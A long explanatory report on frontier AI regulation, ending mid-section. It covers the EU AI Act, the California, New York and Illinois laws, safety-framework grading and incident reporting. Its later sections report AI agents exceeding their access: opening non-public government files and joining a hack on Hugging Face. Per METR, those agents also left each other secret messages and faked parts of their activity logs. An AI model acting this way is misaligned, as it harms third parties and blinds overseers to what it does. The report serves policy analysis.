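# What makes AI regulation robust and effective, and whether governance research gets its share of resources

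## What would it mean for AI regulation to be robust and effective?

AI regulation is the body of binding rules that public authorities impose on companies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. Its newest branch covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, and the few frontier developers that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024. California passed a law aimed only at frontier developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. Two open questions are whether the mechanisms in these laws can do what legislators expect, and whether the research that could improve them gets its share of money and people.

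Regulation is the part of governance in which a public authority makes rules and can enforce them. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, defines its field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" and counts norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions among those systems. Governance in this sense includes a company's internal safety policy or an understanding between rivals, as well as an act of parliament. A governance mechanism is any single device that shapes what developers do, such as a duty to report accidents, an audit, a fine, or a license that a company needs to operate.

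A mechanism is effective only if it changes what developers do and thereby reduces harm. This is hard to test because it requires knowing what companies would have done anyway. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at each level of risk. But the legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily (AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That they publish them now is therefore weak evidence that the law is effective. If the law has an effect, it is on companies that would otherwise have published nothing, or would have dropped their commitments once they became expensive.

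A mechanism is robust if it stays effective when the technology changes, when companies game it, or when political opinion turns against it. Lasting a long time is not enough, since a requirement to file an annual form can stay in force for decades without preventing anything. A promise by every developer to let one respected laboratory test its models might work very well for a year and be gone the next, in which case it would have been effective but not robust.

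### Four jobs

Every regulatory system, whether for aircraft, banks or language models, has to set standards, get information about what companies do, judge whether that conduct meets the standards, and impose consequences when it does not.

An invented case shows how the four jobs depend on each other. A country requires developers to test, before release, whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and to add safeguards that work if it could. A company called Halden trains a model that could. If the law demands only "appropriate" safeguards and nobody has defined the term, Halden can comply by adding a warning message. If the standard is precise, Halden's tests may show that users can get past the safeguards in an afternoon, but the regulator receives a two-page summary that leaves this out. Or the regulator receives all four hundred pages of results but has nobody on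 staff who can see that Halden's testers gave up too early. Or the staff do see it and win in court, but Halden earns back the fine within hours. In each version, three of the jobs are done well, but the model still goes on sale with safeguards that fail.

Regulation works only if all four jobs succeed. If each succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the whole system succeeds with probability *p*⁴, or about 41% when *p* is 80%. The gain from improving one job is proportional to the product of the other three probabilities, so the same improvement helps most when made to the weakest job. Real failures are not independent (a company that expects a ruinous fine has more reason to hide its test results), so the 41% figure means little. The weakest job is still the best place to focus effort, and one way to assess an actual law is to check whether it leaves any of the four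 jobs unassigned.

### The main regimes in December 2026

Four laws and one voluntary agreement set most of the terms for frontier developers in Europe and the United States.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duty | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that offer such models in the EU, wherever their headquarters | Document the model; for models with "systemic risk", also evaluate it and reduce the risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 |
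| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General; a state office for failures to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
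| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; the state emergency agency for failures to register | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six signatories: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Four layers of controls and checks | Nobody | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

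The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording with California's law and repeat its definitions almost line for line. The 10²⁶ figure refers to the arithmetic operations used to train a model. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The laws do not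 cover bias, loss of privacy or unemployment.

California largely lets companies set their own standards. The statute lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer decides what the framework says on each topic and is then liable for breaking its own policy. The state gets information from a transparency report with each new model, periodic summaries of the risks from internal use, incident reports, and employees whom the law protects when they warn of a danger.

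California's rules are weakest on judging whether developers comply. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but no outside body has to check whether a developer follows its framework. The developer only has to describe how it approaches outside assessment. Illinois fills that gap from 2028 with its yearly audit. The company and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result.

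Enforcement falls mainly to each state's attorney general. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, while California allows the safety staff covered by its law to sue over retaliation. All three statutes require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their main civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier-scale model and little revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under that clause if it fails to do so.

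The European rules give the regulator more power. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act have applied since August 2025. The Commission alone supervises them and delegates the work to its AI Office, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office when it suspects a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the substantive rules, but also for withholding a document, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model it wants to evaluate. A developer therefore cannot avoid a penalty simply by withholding information. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that these powers began in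 August 2026 and include restricting a model's access to the market. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, three hundred times California's ceiling for a single violation.

The White House Accord is governance without regulation. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page text with no legal force. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, empower an internal team to check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. On paper, this spreads the work of checking quite well, but the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and the signatories will develop the standards among themselves.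 The Accord provides no consequence beyond embarrassment for a company that ignores all four commitments.

None of this has much of a track record. Of the three state laws, SB 53 has been in force the longest, and it took effect only on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The Paypers reported in November that New York had just opened the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and had created a new office to run the scheme. For now, anyone judging these laws has to rely more on their design and on experience from older industries than on results.

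### Five pressures

Even a system that does all four jobs on its first day may not do them five years later. Five pressures work against it.

Most obviously, robust regulation has to keep working as the technology changes. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations identifies frontier models only as long as training compute tracks danger, and it would miss a smaller model that later proved dangerous. California's legislators anticipated this and required the state's Department of Technology to review the statute's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend updates to the legislature, which is free to ignore them. New York went further and gave its office the power to write implementing rules and to consider additional reporting requirements.

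Companies also look for the easiest way to satisfy rules. Some provisions in the state laws make sense only as a defense against this. They count later fine-tuning toward a model's compute and affiliates' revenue toward a developer's, so a developer gains nothing by splitting up a training run or its company. Gaming is much harder to draft against inside a safety framework, because a developer can write vague commitments that are easy to keep. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less.

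Regulatory capture means that regulation favors the interests of the regulated industry over the public's. It can happen without anyone acting improperly. SB 53 requires frameworks to address how a developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the Accord leaves such practices to regular meetings of its signatories, so the companies strongly influence the standard that others will hold them to. Regulators and developers also draw on the same small pool of experts. For example, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, published in November 2026, lists one writer who has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser who has since moved to OpenAI, though this is not evidence that the study was biased.

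Political change can remove a regulatory mechanism entirely. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls "a full circle, completed in 17 months". A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but federal law can preempt a state statute, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where this happens.

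The last pressure is ignorance about the risks. Aviation regulators can write rules about metal fatigue because investigators have examined many broken aircraft. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and building one would require catastrophes to happen. A rule may therefore target the wrong danger or require a test that predicts nothing, even if everyone follows it in good faith.

### The evidence dilemma

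This ignorance presents legislators with what the literature calls the evidence dilemma. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that legislators can act early and risk entrenching bad rules, or wait for better evidence and risk leaving serious dangers unaddressed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the Carnegie study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the problem in much the same way and adds that some of the evidence has started to arrive. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and have gained unauthorized access to external databases, risks that were hypothetical until recently.

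SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers describe its approach as "trust but verify". Because the companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The disclosures then serve as evidence for later, firmer rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandated transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

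The argument is good but incomplete. The dilemma is most serious for rules that prescribe a particular safeguard, because a wrong prescription wastes effort and may crowd out a better one. It is much less serious for a duty to disclose, which takes some staff time but doesn't steer engineering, and which a legislature can later amend or repeal. A catastrophe, however, can't be reversed. Someone who thinks serious harm is unlikely in the next few years can accept a slow accumulation of evidence, while someone who thinks it likely will find disclosure alone too weak. Their disagreement is mostly about the risk and how soon it might arrive.

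But these laws may produce little evidence, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model qualifies when it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm qualifies when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Under that wording, if a model breaks into another company's database but hurts nobody and does modest damage, the incident may never have to be reported, unless the model also deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A regulator short of evidence would want to study such near misses. The Carnegie writers urge California to make sure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

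Public evidence will also come slowly. California's first summary of incidents is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. These summaries will be yearly, aggregated and anonymized. Officials will see the underlying reports sooner, and it matters a great deal whether they have the staff to learn from them.

Even a transparency law can entrench mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three state laws now amount to a de facto national standard. This spares developers conflicting duties, but it also means that three legislatures would have to correct any flaw in the definitions the laws share.

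### Research on models and research on rules

The way out of the dilemma, if there is one, is to learn faster about both the problem and the possible responses. *Advanced AI governance* divides research in its field into studies that clarify the problem, map which actors could address it and how, or propose concrete policies. It found more organized literature on the problem, much of it technical, than on concrete proposals. A legislator can therefore know a good deal about what might go wrong and still lack a tested design for an audit or a penalty.

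Technical safety research aims to make AI systems behave safely, for instance by aligning their goals with human intentions, working out what happens inside them, or making them reliable under attack, which engineers call robustness. Governance research studies the rules, institutions and incentives under which people build and use AI. Technical AI governance supplies the technical analysis and tools that governance needs, such as methods for evaluating a model or verifying that a company has complied with a rule.

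## How can rules stay useful while the technology keeps changing?

A legislature can use three kinds of rules to make frontier developers prevent a harm. Prescriptive rules specify what developers must do, outcome-based rules specify what result they must avoid, and management-based rules require them to write and follow a plan for managing the risk. California's law is mostly management-based, because it leaves the content of a safety framework to the developer. Whether that was a good choice depends on how much a regulator can know in advance and how fast each kind of rule goes out of date.

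### Three ways to write a rule

A prescriptive rule might order Halden, the invented company whose model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, to remove a list of virology papers from its training data. To write that rule well, the regulator must know which papers matter and whether removing them works for every developer. The rule goes out of date when a better safeguard appears, and until someone rewrites it, Halden has little reason to look for one. Halden can also game the rule by removing the listed papers but keeping a textbook that covers the same material. Coglianese and Crum (2025) give a real-world parallel in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A ban on racial variables would not stop a model from discriminating, because the model can pick up the same pattern from zip codes, and the ban might keep developers from checking for bias.

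An outcome-based rule would forbid Halden from releasing a model that gives amateurs real help with such a virus, but leave the method to the company. The regulator would have to measure the result but wouldn't have to understand the engineering. This kind of rule stays useful longer because the goal stays the same when the methods change. For a catastrophe, though, the result comes too late to be useful, so the regulator has to rely on a proxy such as a test score, and Halden can tune its model to the test.

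Under a management-based rule, Halden would have to work out how its model could cause harm, choose safeguards and ways to check them, put these in a written plan, and follow it. The regulator needs less engineering knowledge at the start but must be able to recognize a bad plan. The rule goes out of date slowly because the plan can change with the model. But companies can game the plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, warn that some will spend as little as they can on analysis and prefer plans that are cheap to carry out. A company also gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find themselves, especially one that is expensive to address, yet these are the hazards for which the regulator most needs the company's expertise.

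Coglianese and Lazer also propose a test for choosing among the three. An outcome-based rule can work if the regulator can measure results easily. A prescriptive rule can work if companies run similar operations with stable technology. Management-based rules make most sense when results are hard to measure and companies differ or keep changing. Frontier AI fits this last case because the technology changes too fast for a prescriptive rule, even though there are few developers and they build broadly similar models. The case for management-based rules would weaken if the technology stabilized.

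Legislators can also mix the three. Coglianese and Crum would accept a prescriptive rule where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to users who ask about self-harm, as long as the developer must still look for problems nobody has listed.

A plan is only useful if the company carries it out, and Coglianese and Lazer model that decision. Planning costs the company *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff *M*, which may be negative and which the company learns only after planning. It expects a penalty *P*₁ if it never plans, and *P*₂ if it plans and then does nothing. Once it has a plan, it therefore carries it out if

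*M* > −*P*₂

and it makes a plan in the first place if

E[max(*M*, −*P*₂)] − *C* > −*P*₁.

Suppose that planning costs $150,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of uncovering a change that saves $1 million, and otherwise uncovers nothing. The expected gain is $100,000, which is less than the cost, so the company won't plan voluntarily. An expected penalty of just over $50,000 for failing to plan is enough to change its mind. It doesn't also need a penalty for failing to make the change, because a company that finds the saving will want to take it.

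Many AI safeguards lose money for the companies that follow them. Suppose an AI developer, Halden, has a plan that requires it to hold back a model for two months, which would cost it $200 million. Halden will follow the plan only if it expects the penalty for breaking it to be more than $200 million. But Halden wrote the plan and could have left out the delay. Raising the penalty for broken promises therefore leads companies to promise less, unless someone also judges whether their plans are good enough.

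### The record in other industries

American meat and poultry plants have worked since the late 1990s under a management-based rule called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Each plant must map its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer report that *Salmonella* prevalence fell by about 10 to 60% after the rule was introduced, depending on the product.

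Compliance was poor. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not finished their hazard analysis. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether workers followed the plant's plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

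These two findings are hard to interpret together. Perhaps even a poor plan makes a plant cleaner, or perhaps *Salmonella* fell for other reasons. Coglianese and Lazer point out that their figures are before-and-after comparisons without controls. Massachusetts, for instance, partly credited its planning law for a 41% fall in companies' use of toxic chemicals during the 1990s. But many New England states without comparable programs also cut toxic emissions faster than the national average.

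Later research on pollution had better comparisons. Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear (2007), *Are management-based regulations effective?*, as evidence that state laws on pollution-prevention planning reduced toxic air pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programs to separate the programs' effect from the general trend, and reports strong evidence that they can affect toxic releases. But Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for management-based strategies to become the mainstay of environmental protection.

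The evidence suggests that a duty to plan often helps somewhat, but this may not carry over to AI. In other industries, researchers could find out whether planning worked because inspectors can test meat for *Salmonella* and factories can count the pounds of chemicals they release. With AI, researchers would have to count the catastrophes that a plan prevented, which nobody can do.

The American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for any agency to study every plan closely. AI regulators have an advantage because there are far fewer frontier developers. A regulator with a few dozen capable staff could read all of their plans and require its approval before a plan takes effect, as Canada does for fish processors.

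### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how specific a requirement should be. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities with a particular protocol is a rule. Rules give companies more certainty. Principles hold up better as the technology changes, but they take more work to enforce because someone has to decide what they require in each case.

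They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. As good practices emerge, the regulator should replace principles with rules, at a pace that can differ between topics. The categories of information that a developer must report are already clear enough for a rule. Methods for preventing misuse change too fast for that, so a standards body might set only an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

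Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and that safety practices are immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices but lack the incentive to serve the public, that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge what companies do, and that rich companies can cope with uncertainty. They say that relying more on rules might be better if adequate safeguards already existed, or if academics could invent them as well as companies can. Nuclear power regulation in the United States took roughly that route, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and adding principles later.

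The weakest assumption is that regulators can judge plans better than they can write rules. Checking an argument is plausibly easier than producing one, but meat inspectors with decades of experience in their industry still could not assess the design of a hazard plan. Schuett and colleagues would answer that this is why they want regulators to build expertise urgently, and perhaps to station some staff permanently in developers' offices. Their proposal therefore needs both flexible duties and close oversight. California has adopted the flexible duties without much of the oversight, so its approach is closer to self-regulation than to their proposal.

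### Whom the rules cover

Every law aimed at frontier AI also needs a test for who must obey it, and that test can become outdated before the rest of the law. The state laws use training compute, counted in operations. A developer can estimate this before training begins, which makes it much more convenient than a measure of danger available only afterwards.

Compute thresholds drift because developers learn to get more out of each operation. Let *h* be the time in which the compute needed for a given capability halves. A model that needs *T* operations today will need only

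*T* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

after *t* years. If *h* were one year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in three years with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold, and the law would not apply. Changes in how developers improve models add to the problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. The state laws count later rounds of training, but a threshold for training compute misses the power that a finished model uses to answer.

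Cheaper chips cause drift in the other direction. As 10²⁶ operations become affordable, companies well behind the frontier will cross the threshold. Whether to lower or raise it depends on why the law exists. If legislators fear a fixed capability, such as help with making a virus, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, even though it will then cover many more developers. If they worry about the newest models because nobody understands them yet, it should rise with the frontier, so a single threshold can't address both concerns.

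A revenue threshold spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded laboratory with no product may train a very capable model while earning almost nothing.

A law can also attach duties to the company as a whole, which is useful when the risk comes from a model that the developer uses only internally, or from several smaller models that work together. Such a law still has to define which companies it covers, perhaps by their spending on AI research. The state laws combine all three approaches. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say that California still has to decide which companies to cover as it implements its law.

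The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider may argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Because compute is a crude measure of risk, this is better than a fixed cutoff, provided that the Commission has people who can tell when the presumption is wrong.

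### What developers' plans commit them to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) have already examined what developers write when they can choose the content themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written for the research organization SaferAI, they graded the frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each company from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher proposed the scores for each part of the assessment, and two others reviewed all of them for consistency.

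Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
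|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded commitments on paper, so a careless company with a detailed framework scores higher than a careful one with a terse framework. Scores depend heavily on what is graded. Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, but AI Lab Watch, which also looked at other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

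Almost no company commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All the companies score below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and they often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Many use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to leave decisions for later, even one as important as whether to pause development. An attorney general would struggle to prove that a company broke a commitment worded this way.

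Companies have also weakened some of their promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Between the two versions, it released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded the draft thresholds. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks, so the public can at least see such changes.

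Legal liability may also lead companies to promise less, though the evidence here is a single case. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. The difference could be innocent, since a compliance document only has to cover what the law requires, but Coglianese and Lazer's model would also predict it.

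Even a strong framework needs people who can carry it out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. It finds that this work has become more professional and routine, but staff often still lack training and support from their organizations. Deng and colleagues want regulation to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Most of the studies concern ordinary AI products, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

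### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A public dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that the framework requires extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

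OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

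The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove its model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, so there was no official interpretation of the clause at the time.

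Whoever was right, OpenAI wrote the commitment, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. It published its interpretation when it released the model, so outsiders could not object beforehand. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. One possible fix comes from contract law, where courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. If regulators did the same with safety frameworks, developers would have a reason to write them clearly.

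### How much evidence a rule needs

Disputes about AI rules often become disputes about evidence. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agreed that evidence is essential but warned against demanding too much of it before acting. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also favors action on risks that are easy to study. Casper and his coauthors therefore want early regulation to help people find and examine risks.

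Both papers would use policy to produce knowledge, so they agree more than their titles suggest. Their agreement doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof until that knowledge is available. As with the evidence dilemma, a sensible answer depends on how much damage a rule would do if it were mistaken.

Management-based rules look attractive here because they make companies investigate their own risks, but the resulting evidence covers only what the companies look for. The SaferAI grading suggests that they rarely commit to looking beyond familiar categories of risk. There is also little evidence on whether companies' practices work. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment. A legislature that relies on companies' disclosures alone may get detailed information only about risks that were already well known.

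### Ways to update a rule

Legislators can plan for their own mistakes through delegated rulemaking, in which the legislature sets the goal and an agency writes and amends the specific requirements. New York's new office has some of this power, and the AI Act as adopted lets the Commission amend the Act's compute threshold. An agency can usually change rules faster than a legislature, but it may fail to update them if it lacks staff who follow the technology or fears a lawsuit over every change.

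Review dates are easier to enact but weaker, because the legislature can ignore the review's recommendations, as it can in California. A sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it, forces a decision but lets opponents end the law by stalling. A better design, where the constitution permits it, would make recommended changes take effect automatically unless the legislature votes them down within a fixed period.

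Triggers tie a duty to an event, for example by requiring stronger security once a model passes a certain test of hacking ability. In principle they stay useful longest, because the duty takes effect when the danger appears rather than on a date someone guessed years earlier. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how they can fail. The cyber condition was met, but under OpenAI's interpretation a second condition also had to hold, and nobody could measure that one properly. A good trigger therefore specifies who does the measuring and what happens when the result is inconclusive. For severe risks, the safeguards should apply until the developer shows they are unnecessary.

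An agency also has to decide when to turn a principle into a rule, and SaferAI's peer ceilings can help it decide. The ceiling for governance is 75%, so some companies have already written down good practices that others could copy. For example, Anthropic's framework describes a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, while the median score on that criterion is zero. Seven of the 12 companies score zero on internal audit, a function that banks have had for decades. An agency could write rules on both now. The ceiling for analyzing risks is only 39%, so a detailed rule there would probably lock in inadequate methods.

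## How can a regulator find out what a developer is doing?

A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed, and what its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by browsing the web) have done recently. A regulator knows none of this unless someone tells it. Public information may not even show which companies the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed California's compute threshold by late January 2026, and that only OpenAI was also known to exceed the revenue threshold. Anthropic and Google were probably missing mainly because they had not published enough about their training compute. New York will avoid this problem by requiring large developers to register.

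A regulator can learn what a developer is doing in four ways. The developer can publish the information or report it to the government after an incident, an employee can pass it on, or the regulator can demand it. Two breaches by OpenAI's agents in 2026 tested all four. In June, an agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

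### What developers publish

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists what California's transparency reports must contain. Many of the items are ordinary product information, such as the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, and its intended uses. Large developers must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. These are the useful part, because outside experts can compare them across companies and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

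But the law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment has to be. An analysis by the California State Assembly pointed out that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess risks. Halden, the invented company with the virus model, could write that its experts had tested the safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company might sincerely believe this, and nobody outside would learn that the testers gave up too early. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers comply if they already give the required information in a system card, the report that usually accompanies a new model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.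 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that without a systematic check, enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

Publication also comes too late for some risks. Developers must publish the transparency report when they give outsiders access to a model. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports, from OpenAI's own account, that the agents ran mainly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards. For internal use, California relies on confidential summaries that large developers send to its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally every three months. The statute, reproduced on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires developers to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic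 risk from such use, so a developer that assesses little has little to summarize.

### What counts as an incident

Incident reports are supposed to fill these gaps, since they cover events that a developer would rather not publish. California requires a report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps when an attack is still under way or when others can still fix the same vulnerability, but a report written sooner will contain more guesses.

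The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it, and New York gave up the better definition. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the September 2025 version of New York's bill would have covered hacks that only threatened harm, whereas California's law required physical harm. New York's amended law uses California's narrower definition, so except under the clause on models that deceive their own developer, both states will hear about most incidents only after the harm is done.

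California applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack within weeks. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the statute, because nobody was hurt and no known damage came close to $1 billion, but it means that the law required no report on the most prominent AI incident of its first year.

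Whether the law covers internal testing is less clear than press coverage suggested. KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower in the statute's text, which the Institute for Law & AI quotes. Only the deception clause has an exception for testing, and it applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive the company. In late August the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. One could argue that this was deception outside any test for deception, so the clause applied.

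The argument would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define "materially". More importantly, the developer is the first to decide whether the clause applies. If Halden reads it narrowly and files nothing, the state never sees the logs that might lead it to disagree. Snow gave his answer about two weeks before METR published its findings.

### Who learned what, and when

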